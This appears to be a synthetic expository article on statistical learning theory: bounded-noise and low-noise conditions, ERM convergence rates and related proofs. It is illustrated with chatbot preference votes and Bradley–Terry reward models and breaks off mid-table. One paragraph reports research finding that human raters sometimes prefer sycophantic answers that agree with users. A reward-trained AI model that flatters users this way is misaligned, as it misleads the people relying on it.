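# Bounded-noise and low-noise conditions in learning from noisy human labels

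## Learning a yes-or-no rule from labels that are sometimes wrong

Binary classification is the task of sorting items into two groups, labelled 1 and 0, with a rule that a computer learns from examples. People usually supply the labels, and because they disagree, get tired and make mistakes, the same item can be labelled 1 one day and 0 the next. Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how accurate a learned rule can be, given the number of labels used to learn it. When labels are noisy, that accuracy depends heavily on what share of items are almost equally likely to be labelled 1 or 0.

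### A pair of answers as one item

Chatbot Arena, a public website, is a typical source of such labels. A visitor types a question, two anonymous language models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies 1.26 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Companies that train chatbots buy similar judgments from paid raters, sometimes on a finer scale. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes an early eight-point scale for how strongly a rater prefers one answer. The developers reduced these ratings to a binary signal before training.

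This becomes a classification problem if we treat the question and its two answers, in the order shown, as a single item x. The label is 1 if the rater picks the first answer and 0 if the rater picks the second. A rule is any function that takes such an item and returns 1 or 0. The only difference from ordinary binary classification is that swapping the two answers should swap the label.

Making the votes binary discards some information. Arena also has buttons for a tie and for "both are bad", and "both are bad" received 17.1% of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied. Its share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month on pairs of models that had not changed, while the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. The standard theory assumes that all labels come independently from one fixed distribution. Labels for "is this answer acceptable?" would have violated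 that assumption within months, but labels for "which is better?" seem to fit it much better, at least on average. The public log contains no prompt text, so nobody can use it to check any single question.

We write η(x) for the probability that item x receives the label 1. This probability accounts for everything that varies from one labelling to the next, including who the rater is and how closely they read. If 80 in 100 raters would give x the label 1, η(x) = 0.8. The best possible rule, which statisticians call the Bayes classifier, uses η to give each item its more probable label. It still disagrees with one rater in five on an item with η(x) = 0.8, and in general its error rate on x is the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x). Since no rule can avoid these errors, it is sensible to judge a learner by its excess error, which is its error rate minus that of the Bayes classifier.

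Work on human preferences usually adds an assumption about the shape of η. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a number r, its reward, and sets

η(x) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

Equal rewards give a probability of 1/2, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it. The best possible rule under this model picks the answer with the higher reward.

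*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the logistic function. Every answer has a fixed reward, each annotator adds a personal bias to each reward and picks the answer with the higher total, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. If that difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model, which has a slightly different curve. The paper attributes the preference for the logistic version to empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

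### What a wrong call costs

Excess error has a simple formula, and most of the theory of noisy labels rests on it. Fix an item x and a rule t. If t(x) = 1, the label differs from the rule's output with probability 1 − η(x); if t(x) = 0, with probability η(x). Where t agrees with the best possible rule, the two have the same error and the difference is zero. Where t disagrees, t incurs the larger of η(x) and 1 − η(x) while the best possible rule incurs the smaller, and the gap between them is |2η(x) − 1|. Averaging over a randomly drawn item X gives

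excess error of t = E[ |2η(X) − 1| · 1{t(X) differs from the best possible rule} ],

where E is the average and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning*, use this identity to tie a learner's error to the behaviour of η around 1/2. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, read the weight |2η(x) − 1| as a measure of how easy x is to classify.

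A wrong call on an item with η = 0.9 raises the chance of disagreeing with its label by 0.8. With η = 0.51, the increase is only 0.02, forty times less, but the mistake is far harder to avoid. If a learner could collect m labels on a single item, the share of 1s among them would typically differ from η by up to about 1/(2√m). To tell which side of 1/2 η is on, the learner needs that difference to be smaller than |η − 1/2|. This takes roughly 1/|2η − 1|² labels, which is about two when η = 0.9 and 2,500 when η = 0.51.

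When an input's labels are nearly a coin flip, predicting the less likely label adds very little to the expected error, but preventing that mistake takes many labels. Halving the gap between the label's probability and one half halves the added error but quadruples the number of labels needed. Near coin flips slow learning because the number of labels needed grows faster than the added error shrinks. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they are the pairs whose rewards are nearly equal.

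### Majority label or true answer

"Noise" can mean disagreement between raters or errors in their labels. Raters may disagree because one prefers a short answer and another a thorough one, and neither is wrong. The natural target is then the label that most raters would give. In other cases the item has a true answer and the labels are sometimes wrong, so the target is the true answer.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, model both the case where each item has one true label and the case where each annotator has a separate true label for it. Their examples of corrupted labels come from checking factual claims. An annotator without medical expertise may mark a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false every time, and a distracted annotator may correctly judge that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then get it wrong when asked a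 second time. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, count differing labels as variation if the annotators have valid reasons for them, and as error if they don't.

Disagreements over which chatbot answer is better look more like variation than corruption. Lambert notes that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an estimate that pure error explains under a quarter of the disagreements in two preference datasets. But a developer who wants a truthful chatbot still cares about the truth on at least some items, so it helps to know when the two targets coincide.

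Suppose every item has one true answer, and raters get item x wrong with probability ρ(x). If the true answer is 1, then η(x) = 1 − ρ(x), which is above 1/2 exactly when ρ(x) is below 1/2. If the true answer is 0, then η(x) = ρ(x), which is below 1/2 under the same condition. So the majority label is correct on every item only if raters mislabel each item less than half the time.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a more general version, in which x does not fully settle the truth. Let η*(x) be the probability that the true answer is 1, and let raters flip it with a probability ρ(x) that doesn't depend on which answer is true. A line of algebra gives

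2η(x) − 1 = (1 − 2ρ(x)) · (2η*(x) − 1).

When ρ(x) is below 1/2, the two sides of the equation have the same sign, so the best possible rule for the labels is also the best possible rule for the truth. Substituting that equation into the excess-error identity shows that excess error measured against the truth is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ_max) times excess error measured against the labels, where ρ_max is the largest flip probability. This factor is 5 if raters are wrong at most 40% of the time on any item, and 50 if they are wrong at most 49% of the time.

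The problem is worse when the chance of a flip depends on the true answer. Suppose an item's true answer is 1 with probability η* = 0.6, and raters misread a true 1 in 30% of cases but never misread a true 0. They mislabel the item only 18% of the time, but the probability that they label it 1 is η = 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the best rule for the labels gives 0 where the truth favours 1. Cannings and colleagues show exactly when the best rule for the labels agrees with the best rule for the truth. Let ρ₁ and ρ₀ be the flip rates of true 1s and true 0s, with ρ₀ + ρ₁ < 1. On an item with η* above 1/2, the two rules agree only if ρ₁ − ρ₀ is smaller than (2η* − 1)(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁), so the closer η* is to 1/2, the less ρ₁ can exceed ρ₀. In the example, the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 0.14, so the rules disagree.

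People can be wrong more than half the time. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most respondents said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. A learner that trains on such answers will learn "yes", and further labels will only make it more certain. A majority vote can even be less accurate than a single person. Prelec and colleagues had art professionals estimate the prices of artworks, and for a $100,000 piece the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, while a majority vote of the panel was right only 10% of the time.

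Raters of chatbots may make errors of this kind. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people sometimes prefer a convincingly written answer that agrees with the user's beliefs over a correct one. This finding doesn't establish whether a majority would do so on any particular item, which is what matters for the best rule. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the question on three preference datasets and reports a weaker pattern. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. This suggests that raters favour flattery in some cases rather than in general.

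Faster learning does not help on inputs where most labels are wrong, because an excess-error guarantee for noisy labels bounds the gap in error between the learned rule and the best rule for predicting those labels. The Bradley–Terry model does not solve this problem either. Under that model, the answer with the higher reward always wins the majority, so a reward that fits the votes well will reproduce the majority's mistakes.

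### How fast the error falls

A real learner doesn't know η. It has only n labelled items and a class of candidate rules. The obvious method is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which chooses the rule in the class that disagrees with the fewest training labels. If the class is rich, ERM may choose a rule that fits the noise by chance.

The VC dimension V, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures that richness as the size of the largest set of items that the class can label in every possible way. Consider rules of the form "pick the first answer if it is at least c words longer than the second". Any single pair can get either label, depending on c. But with two pairs, no c gives a 1 to the pair with the smaller difference in length and a 0 to the pair with the larger one, so V = 1. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features of an answer, the rules that pick the answer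 with the higher reward have V = d. *Localization of VC Classes* (2016) describes V as the right complexity measure for ERM when nothing restricts the distribution of the data.

Massart and Nédélec make the strong assumption that the best possible rule belongs to the class. *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions* (2019) points out that without this assumption, a learner restricted to the class can do no better than the best rule in the class, which may be considerably worse than the best possible rule.

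Given the assumption, there are two classical results. If the noise can be anything, the expected excess error of ERM is at most a constant times √(V/n), and no learner can improve on that order for every distribution. If the labels are noiseless, so that η(x) is always 0 or 1, the order is V/n. (ERM can lose a logarithmic factor in the noiseless case. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, recount how a majority vote over many ERM rules, each trained on a carefully chosen subsample, removes it.)

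With V = 100 and n = 10,000, and ignoring constants, the excess error is 0.1 if it falls like n^(−1/2) and 0.01 if it falls like 1/n. Halving it takes four times as many labels in the first case and twice as many in the second. The n^(−1/2) rate is called slow, and any quicker rate, up to about 1/n, is called fast. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (2007) uses the same cutoff.

A rough calculation shows where the slow rate comes from. Suppose there are V equally likely items, and the class can label them in every possible way. Each item then receives about n/V labels, which is too few to determine reliably which label is more likely for an item whose weight |2η − 1| is about √(V/n) or less. If every item has weight √(V/n), the learner will get some constant fraction of them wrong, and its excess error, which is that fraction times the weight, is of order √(V/n).

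Without noise, one label is enough to learn an item's correct answer, so the learner can err only on items it has not seen. In the worst case, V − 1 items are so rare that each appears about once on average in n draws. Together these items make up about V/n of the data, and more than a third of them will be missing from the sample, so the error is of order V/n.

The slow-rate construction is rather artificial because it needs η to approach 1/2 as the dataset grows, and nothing about real raters ties their disagreement to the size of the dataset. An earlier bound, which Massart and Nédélec credit to Luc Devroye and Gábor Lugosi, lies between the two regimes. It is of order √(LV/n), up to a logarithmic factor, where L is the error of the best possible rule. It gets down to V/n only when the labels are almost noiseless.

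But suppose η is 1/4 or 3/4 on every item. Then L = 1/4 and the bound still falls at the slow rate, even though about four labels give a fair indication of any item's majority label, however large n is. So the total amount of noise seems to be the wrong thing to measure. Massart and Nédélec noticed that the worst distributions for the Devroye–Lugosi bound are those that let η come arbitrarily close to 1/2, which suggests measuring how much of the data has η near 1/2. The bounded-noise condition rules out such items, while the low-noise condition allows a few. Hanneke and colleagues give a practical reason to want the weaker condition, which is that some images are blurry and some texts are ambiguous, whoever labels them.

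## 1988 to 2004: from random label flips to the low-noise condition

The first theory of learning from wrong labels assumed that every label has the same chance of being wrong. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, made this assumption for a learner that must find the correct rule among M candidates. Their example is a customs official who wants to recognise smugglers by sight. During training, the official labels every traveller by searching them.

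If the searches never miss anything, the official can keep any rule that fits all of them. A rule that misjudges more than a share ε of travellers fits all n searches with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below e^(−εn). There are at most M such rules, so after (1/ε) ln(M/δ) searches, each of them has failed at least once with probability at least 1 − δ. But if the official overlooks even one suitcase, this method can fail, because there may be no rule on the list that fits every search.

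Angluin and Laird let each label flip independently with a fixed probability ρ below 1/2, and had the learner choose the rule that contradicts the fewest labels, which is ERM. A rule that is wrong about a share d of items contradicts a label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability d(1 − ρ), or if the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − d)ρ. The total is ρ + d(1 − 2ρ). The correct rule contradicts labels at rate ρ, so a rule with d above ε contradicts them at a rate more than ε(1 − 2ρ) higher. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value, shows that 2 ln(2M/δ)/(ε(1 − 2ρ))² labels are enough to reveal this gap.

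Even with ρ = 0.4 the learner succeeds, though it needs 25 times as many labels as that formula gives for ρ = 0. An adversary does much more harm than random flips. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Michael Kearns and Ming Li about an adversary who can replace a share of the examples, both items and labels, with whatever does the most harm. Once that share reaches ε, no learner can guarantee an error below ε.

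Real raters flip labels more often on harder items, so a natural relaxation lets the flip probability ρ(x) vary from item to item, up to a ceiling ρ_max below 1/2. If each item has one true answer, then |2η(x) − 1| = 1 − 2ρ(x), so this ceiling is equivalent to the bounded-noise condition with h = 1 − 2ρ_max. The argument for ERM still holds, because a rule that is wrong about a share d of items has an expected error on the noisy labels at least dh higher than the correct rule's.

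Hanneke and colleagues credit bounded noise to Massart and Nédélec and to a 1988 paper by Robert Sloan. Sloan (1992), in *Corrigendum to Types of Noise in Data for Concept Learning*, withdrew one of that paper's algorithms, but it dealt with errors in an item's description, not its label.

### The boundary between two populations

The low-noise condition has a different origin, in statistics. In discriminant analysis, we have a sample from each of two populations and want to decide which population a new observation came from. Let f and g be their probability densities. If the populations are equally common, the best rule is to choose the first wherever f is at least g. The probability that an observation x came from the first population is then η(x) = f(x)/(f(x) + g(x)), which is close to 1/2 where the densities are nearly equal.

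Mammen and Tsybakov (1999), in *Smooth Discrimination Analysis*, allowed observations whose labels are close to a coin flip, but assumed that the region where f and g differ by at most u has size at most a constant times u^a. The exponent a depends on how the two densities cross. If f − g passes through zero at a steady slope, then a = 1. If its first r derivatives are zero at the crossing, then a = 1/(r + 1), and the flatter crossing leaves more observations close to a coin flip.

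They found that the excess error can fall faster than n^(−1/2) even though the populations overlap. For example, suppose the best region is a convex set in the plane, the two samples are equally large, and a = 1. Then the excess error of ERM over convex sets falls at the rate n^(−4/7), and no other method achieves a faster rate.

They also thought that plug-in rules, which first estimate the densities or η and then apply the cutoff, could not achieve such rates. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* later showed that these rules can, and refuted the conjectures that plug-in rules generally converge more slowly than ERM and that 1/n is the best achievable rate.

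In *Optimal Aggregation of Classifiers in Statistical Learning*, Tsybakov (2004) applied the condition to ordinary classification and stated it in terms of η, the form used today.

### The two conditions side by side

The letter t already stands for a rule, so we write u for a distance from 1/2.

**Bounded noise.** There is an h > 0 such that |2η(x) − 1| ≥ h for every item x.

**Low noise.** There are constants a > 0 and C such that, for every u > 0,

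P( |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ u ) ≤ C·u^a.

Tsybakov asks for the second inequality only when u is small, but raising C extends it to every u.

Bounded noise implies low noise for every a, with C = (2/h)^a. If u is below h/2, the share of items within u of 1/2 is zero. If u is at least h/2, the bound (2u/h)^a is at least 1, so the share cannot exceed it. Conversely, suppose the low-noise inequality holds for every a with C = (2/h)^a and the same h. For any u below h/2, the bound goes to zero as a grows, so the share of items within u of 1/2 must be zero. This is bounded noise, except perhaps on a set of items with probability zero. Arlot and Bartlett (2011), in *Margin-adaptive model selection in statistical learning*, accordingly treat bounded noise as the case a = +∞.

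The constant C matters in this limit. Suppose the share of items within u of 1/2 is e^(−1/u) for every u below 1/2. This distribution satisfies the low-noise condition for every finite a, but C has to grow roughly like (a/e)^a, which is faster than (2/h)^a for any fixed h > 0. Bounded noise fails because some items are arbitrarily close to a coin flip.

Authors describe the same exponent in three ways:

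| a | α = a/(1 + a) | θ = (1 + a)/a | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | no restriction on the noise |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | the share near 1/2 is proportional to the distance |
| 3 | 3/4 | 4/3 | near coin flips are rare |
| ∞ | 1 | 1 | bounded noise |

The original papers use α for different quantities. Tsybakov writes α for a and κ for θ, while Hanneke and colleagues write α for a/(1 + a), as the table does.

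### From near coin flips to disagreement

The low-noise condition describes items, but it can be used in proofs about learning rules because it implies that a rule with a small excess error must agree with the best possible rule on most items.

Let D(t) be the probability that a rule t differs from the best possible rule on a random item, and let e(t) be its excess error. As before, a difference on an item x costs |2η(x) − 1|. Pick any u > 0 and ignore the differences on items within u of a coin flip. Those items have total probability at most C·u^a, and every remaining difference costs more than 2u. Therefore

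e(t) ≥ 2u·( D(t) − C·u^a ).

We can choose u freely. Setting C·u^a = D(t)/2 makes the bracket D(t)/2 and gives e(t) ≥ u·D(t), with u = (D(t)/(2C))^(1/a). Solving for D(t),

D(t) ≤ (2C)^(1/(1+a)) · e(t)^(a/(1+a)).

This is essentially Tsybakov's proof, except that Tsybakov picks the u that maximizes the lower bound and so gets a slightly better constant. Under bounded noise, every difference has weight at least h in e(t), so e(t) ≥ h·D(t), and therefore D(t) ≤ e(t)/h.

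Under the low-noise condition with a = 1 and C = 1, a rule with excess error 0.0002 can differ from the best possible rule on up to 2% of items, compared with at most 0.04% under bounded noise with h = 0.5.

The general form of these inequalities,

D(t) ≤ B·e(t)^α for every rule t in the class, with constants B and α between 0 and 1,

is the Bernstein condition. Hanneke and colleagues trace it to papers from 2004 and 2006 that extended the low-noise condition.

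If the Bernstein condition holds for every possible rule and α is below 1, it is equivalent to the low-noise condition. To derive the low-noise condition from it, let t differ from the best possible rule exactly on the items within u of 1/2. On each of these items, t's chance of error exceeds the best rule's by at most 2u, so e(t) ≤ 2u·D(t). Substituting this into the Bernstein condition gives D(t) ≤ B^(1/(1−α))·(2u)^(α/(1−α)), where α/(1 − α) = a. Since D(t) is the share of items within u of 1/2, this is the low-noise condition.

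But that rule may not belong to the learner's class, and then the Bernstein condition is weaker. Suppose the class has only two rules, "always pick the first answer" and "always pick the second", and a majority of raters prefer the first answer on every item. The rules differ on every item, and the second has excess error E[2η(X) − 1]. The Bernstein condition then holds with α = 1 and B = 1/E[2η(X) − 1], even if raters are arbitrarily close to evenly split on many items, because the learner never has to decide about those items one by one.

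### Why agreement speeds up learning

The finite list of M rules shows how this produces a faster rate. Suppose the best possible rule is on the list. For a rule t and a labelled item, let Z be 1 if only t differs from the label, −1 if only the best possible rule does, and 0 if the two rules agree. The expected value of Z is e(t). ERM can choose t only if t makes no more training mistakes than the best possible rule, which means that the average of Z over the n training labels is zero or less. That average is then at least e(t) below its expected value.

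Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that Z lies between −1 and 1. It says that a shortfall of e(t) has probability at most exp(−n·e(t)²/2). If e(t) is above √(2 log(M/δ)/n), this is less than δ/M. Adding up over the M rules, ERM avoids every rule that bad with probability at least 1 − δ. Its excess error is therefore at most

√(2 log(M/δ)/n),

which is the slow rate.

This calculation wastes information. If two rules agree on 99% of items, Z is zero for 99 labels in 100, and the average of Z fluctuates far less than Hoeffding's inequality allows for. The variance of Z is at most the expected value of Z², and Z² is 1 exactly when the rules disagree. Under bounded noise,

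Var(Z) ≤ D(t) ≤ e(t)/h.

Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account. If Z has variance at most σ², it bounds the probability of a shortfall of e(t) by

exp( −n·e(t)² / (2σ² + 4e(t)/3) ).

Now put in σ² = e(t)/h. Since h is at most 1, the denominator is at most (10/3)·e(t)/h, and one factor of e(t) cancels. The probability is at most exp(−(3/10)·n·h·e(t)), which is below δ/M once e(t) exceeds (10/3)·log(M/δ)/(nh). So with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess error of ERM is at most

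(10/3)·log(M/δ)/(nh).

Yan, in *Fast rate under margin condition*, reaches the same bound with 4 in place of 10/3.

With 1,000 rules, 10,000 labels, δ = 0.05 and a margin of h = 0.5, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an excess error of at most 0.045, and Bernstein's guarantees at most 0.0066. In this example, Hoeffding's bound is the better one when h is below about 0.07, so a very small positive margin does not improve the guarantee at that sample size.

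The same argument improves the result for constant flips, where h = 1 − 2ρ and a rule that is wrong about a share ε of items has excess error hε. The bound above then requires about (10/3)·log(M/δ)/(εh²) labels, whereas Angluin and Laird's proof requires 2 ln(2M/δ)/(ε²h²). For ε = 0.01, the first number is roughly sixty times smaller. Both results are for ERM, so the saving comes entirely from a better analysis.

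Near coin flips weaken the argument because they let a rule differ from the best one on many items at almost no cost. Comparing the two rules then involves many noisy labels and only a small difference in expected error. Under the low-noise condition we can still use Var(Z) ≤ B·e(t)^α, with α = a/(1 + a). Since e(t) is at most 1, it is no larger than e(t)^α, and the denominator in Bernstein's inequality is at most (2B + 4/3)·e(t)^α. The probability that ERM prefers t to the best possible rule is then at most

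exp( −n·e(t)^(2−α) / (2B + 4/3) ),

so with probability at least 1 − δ the excess error is at most

( (2B + 4/3)·log(M/δ)/n )^(1/(2−α)).

The exponent 1/(2 − α) equals (1 + a)/(2 + a). The last column of the next table omits constants and uses log(M/δ)/n = 1/10,000.

| a | Excess error falls like | Labels needed to halve it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many | 0.01 |
| 1 | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times as many | 0.0022 |
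| 3 | n^(−4/5) | 2.4 times as many | 0.00063 |
| ∞ | n^(−1) | 2 times as many | 0.0001 |

The learner doesn't have to know a. ERM counts mistakes the same way whatever the noise, and its error falls faster when the noise is more favourable.

Lecué (2007), in *Optimal rates of aggregation in classification under low noise assumption*, proved that ERM's expected excess error is at most of order (log M/n)^((1+a)/(2+a)) and that no method can improve on this order for every list of M rules. The rough calculation behind the slow rate extends to this case, except that the hard items, those with |2η − 1| = w, make up only a share w^a of the data. If there are log₂ M equally common hard items, each receives about n·w^a/log₂ M labels. Once w falls to about (log₂ M/n)^(1/(2+a)), that is too few to determine an item's majority label, and the excess error is of order w·w^a = (log₂ M/n)^((1+a)/(2+a)).

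All of this assumes that the best possible rule is on the list. Lecué also bounded the error of ERM when it isn't. If the smallest excess error on the list is e₀, the excess error of ERM is at most e₀ plus a constant times the rate above plus a term of order √(e₀^α·log M/n), and this last term is unavoidable in general. If e₀ stays fixed as the data grow, the last term falls only like n^(−1/2), even under bounded noise. This seems a serious limitation in practice, since nobody can expect a short list of rules to contain the best possible one.

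Arlot and Bartlett observe that the known proofs of these upper bounds use the noise condition only to relate excess error to the variance of Z. They therefore replace the condition with the general assumption that e(t) is at least φ(√Var(Z)) for some convex, non-decreasing function φ. Bounded noise gives φ(z) = hz², and low noise gives a constant times z^(2θ). They also let φ differ between classes of rules, because a small class may not involve the difficult comparisons that a large one does.

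### A logistic score gives a = 1

To see which exponent to expect, suppose η(x) = σ(s(x)) for some score s, such as the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry model, and suppose the probability density of s lies between two positive constants c₁ and c₂ near zero. This means that pairs with almost equal rewards are neither absent nor overly concentrated.

The probability η is within u of 1/2 when |s| is at most ln((1 + 2u)/(1 − 2u)), which is about 4u for small u. The share of such pairs is therefore roughly between 8c₁u and 8c₂u. The upper bound gives the low-noise condition with a = 1, and the lower bound rules out any larger a. If ERM chooses from a finite list of rules that contains the best possible one, its excess error falls like n^(−2/3).

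Bounded noise fails here for every h. If the score follows a standard normal distribution, about 16% of pairs have η between 0.45 and 0.55, and about 3.2% have η between 0.49 and 0.51. The share shrinks in proportion to the width of the interval but never reaches zero. Hanneke and colleagues make the same contrast using logistic regression, where bounded noise requires the score to be at least some fixed distance from zero for practically every item, which excludes many natural distributions. Discarding all pairs with a reward gap below 1 would restore bounded noise with h of about 0.46, but that requires knowing the rewards, which are usually what the labels are meant to reveal.

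Other exponents require a different distribution of scores near zero. If the density of the score shrinks in proportion to |s|, then a = 2. If it grows without limit near zero, like |s|^(−1/2), then a = 1/2. If a fixed share of pairs are exact ties, the condition fails for every a above 0. Either choice on a tie has the same expected error, but the random labels on ties still make it harder to compare rules that treat ties differently.

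Tsybakov describes the same range of cases for items spread along a line without gaps or clusters, where η crosses 1/2 at a single point. If η jumps across 1/2, a = ∞. If it crosses at a steady slope, a = 1, and if it has a long plateau near 1/2, the value of a is close to 0. So a = 1 is a sensible default when η varies smoothly and nothing keeps items away from the boundary, though a dataset of very similar answers could have a smaller a.

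### Tsybakov's rate for infinite classes

Most useful classes contain infinitely many rules, so the sum over M rules is useless for them. Tsybakov measured the size of such a class by its bracketing entropy. Each rule corresponds to the set of items it labels 1. A bracket is a pair of sets, one inside the other, and it contains every rule whose set lies between them. Its width is the probability that a random item falls in the outer set but not the inner one. The bracketing entropy at width ε is the logarithm of the smallest number of brackets of width at most ε needed to contain the whole class.

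Tsybakov assumed that this entropy is at most a constant times ε^(−q), for some q between 0 and 1. A larger q means a richer class. If items are points in d dimensions and the boundary between the two labels has about γ bounded derivatives, then q = (d − 1)/γ, so smoother boundaries make the class smaller.

Under this assumption and the low-noise condition, the expected excess error of ERM is at most of order

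n^( −(1+a)/(2+a+qa) ).

The proof follows the same two steps as for a finite list. The fluctuations of the training error give, up to constants and with high probability, e(t) ≤ D(t)^((1−q)/2)/√n for the rule t that ERM picks. The low-noise condition bounds D(t) by a constant times e(t)^(a/(1+a)), and substituting this bound and solving for e(t) gives the rate. As q goes to 0, the exponent approaches the one for a finite list. As q goes to 1, it approaches 1/2 and the advantage of low noise vanishes. For a boundary in the plane with two bounded derivatives, q = 1/2, and the rate is n^(−4/7) if a = 1 and n^(−2/3) under bounded noise. Tsybakov also proved that no method can beat these rates over all rules with boundaries of a given smoothness.

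Without any noise condition, the same analysis gives n^(−1/2) for every q below 1. This helped explain why earlier papers seemed to contradict one another. Some had reported rates between n^(−1/2) and 1/n, while others had found rates no faster than n^(−1/2), or even slower. Tsybakov pointed out that the papers studied different sets of distributions. Those with the slower rates put no limit on how much of the data lies near η = 1/2, and some also allowed extremely irregular boundaries.

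The "aggregation" in the title is for a learner who doesn't know how rich a class it needs. Tsybakov's procedure runs ERM in each of several classes, ordered by size, then picks the smallest class containing a rule whose training error is close to that of the ERM rule in every larger class. The required closeness depends on how often the two rules disagree on the training items, so the test is stricter for rules that are nearly the same. The procedure uses neither a nor the true q, and its error exceeds the best rate by at most a logarithmic factor.

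This left a gap for classes described by their VC dimension, V. Unlike V, the number of brackets depends on the distribution of the items, because the brackets have to enclose each rule over the whole population, and V gives no ready bound on that number. Tsybakov used VC classes mainly as a convenient way to approximate sets with smooth boundaries, and how well they do so was an open question.

The 2004 result also keeps the noise condition fixed as n grows, and its constants hide the effect of h, so it does not show how large the margin must be, for a given V and n, to help at all. Massart and Nédélec replaced bracketing with a more general way of measuring a class and let h vary with n.

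## 2006 to 2026: how much bounded noise speeds up learning

Massart and Nédélec handled infinite classes by bounding the largest misleading fluctuation among all rules close to the best one. Their theorem works for any noise condition that limits how often a rule can disagree with the best one, given its excess error.

### Local fluctuations and a fixed point

Suppose for now that the best possible rule is in the class. For a rule t, let G(t) be the amount by which the training sample understates t's excess error. That is, G(t) equals e(t) minus the gap between the training error rates of t and of the best possible rule. ERM picks a rule t̂ that makes no more training mistakes than the best possible rule, so this gap is zero or negative for t̂, and

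e(t̂) ≤ G(t̂).

So ERM can choose a rule with large excess error only if none of that excess shows up in the sample. Two functions control how likely that is.

The function w converts excess error into distance. Take √D(t) as the distance between t and the best possible rule, where D(t) is still the probability that they differ on a random item. Then w must satisfy

√D(t) ≤ w(√e(t)) for every rule t.

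Under bounded noise, D(t) ≤ e(t)/h, so w(ε) = ε/√h. Under low noise, w(ε) is a constant times ε^(a/(1+a)). With no noise condition, we know only that D(t) ≤ 1, because it is a probability, so we take w(ε) = 1.

The function φ measures local fluctuations. Among the rules within distance σ of the best one, the expected value of the largest G(t) must be at most φ(σ)/√n. When a rule nearly always agrees with the best rule, chance has little effect on how the two compare in the sample, so φ(σ) is small when σ is small.

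Now combine the two. Every rule with excess error up to ε² lies within distance w(ε) of the best rule, so the largest G among these rules averages at most φ(w(ε))/√n. If that is well below ε², chance can't hide an excess error of size ε². The two quantities are equal at the solution ε* of

√n · ε² = φ(w(ε)).

Massart and Nédélec prove that, for every y ≥ 1, the excess error of ERM is at most K·y·ε*² with probability at least 1 − e^(−y). The constant K doesn't depend on V, n or h, and its value may differ from one formula to the next.

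The argument so far treats one value of ε at a time, but nobody knows in advance how large ERM's excess error will be. The proof covers all values at once by giving each rule a weight. Fix a number x and let R be the largest value of

G(t) / (e(t) + x²)

over all rules in the class. If R is below 1/2, then e(t̂) ≤ G(t̂) ≤ (e(t̂) + x²)/2, which rearranges to e(t̂) ≤ x². It remains to show that R is probably below 1/2 when x² is a large enough multiple of y·ε*².

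Grouping the rules by excess error shows that the average of R is at most a constant times ε*/x. Talagrand's inequality then limits how far R rises above its average. Like Bernstein's inequality, it uses the variance, but it applies to the largest of infinitely many fluctuations. The weights matter here too, because rules far from the best one have noisier values of G, and dividing by e(t) + x² stops them from dominating R. Devroye and Lugosi also derived their earlier bound from a weighted process, and Massart and Nédélec attribute the difference between the two results to the choice of weight.

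The same theorem shows why classification needs a noise condition. If the task is to estimate η itself under squared loss, the excess loss is the mean squared distance from η, so w(ε) is proportional to ε whatever the noise. In classification without such a condition, a rule can be far from the best one and still have almost no excess loss.

### The rate for a class of VC dimension V

To apply the theorem to a VC class, we need φ. If there were only M rules within distance σ, the largest G would be around σ·√(log M/n), because each G(t) has a standard deviation of at most σ/√n. A VC class may have infinitely many rules nearby, but most of them are nearly identical. A bound by David Haussler limits the logarithm of the number of rules that are more than σ apart to a constant times V(1 + log(1/σ)). This leads to

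φ(σ) = K·σ·√( V(1 + log(1/σ)) ).

With no noise condition, w = 1 and the fixed point is ε*² = K√(V/n), which is the slow rate. With bounded noise, we substitute σ = ε/√h, divide both sides by ε and square:

ε² = K · (V/(nh)) · (1 + log(√h/ε)).

Since ε² is then at least V/(nh), the ratio √h/ε is at most √(nh²/V). The expected excess error of ERM is therefore at most

- K·√(V/n) if h ≤ √(V/n),
- K·(V/(nh))·(1 + log(nh²/V)) if h > √(V/n).

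The change comes at h = √(V/n) because, at that value, n labels spread evenly over V items give each item n/V = 1/h² labels, which is about how many it takes to identify the item's majority label.

For V = 100 and n = 100,000, ignoring constants, the excess error without the condition is about 0.032. The margin starts to matter at h ≈ 0.032.

| h | Closest split among raters | V/(nh) | With the logarithmic factor |
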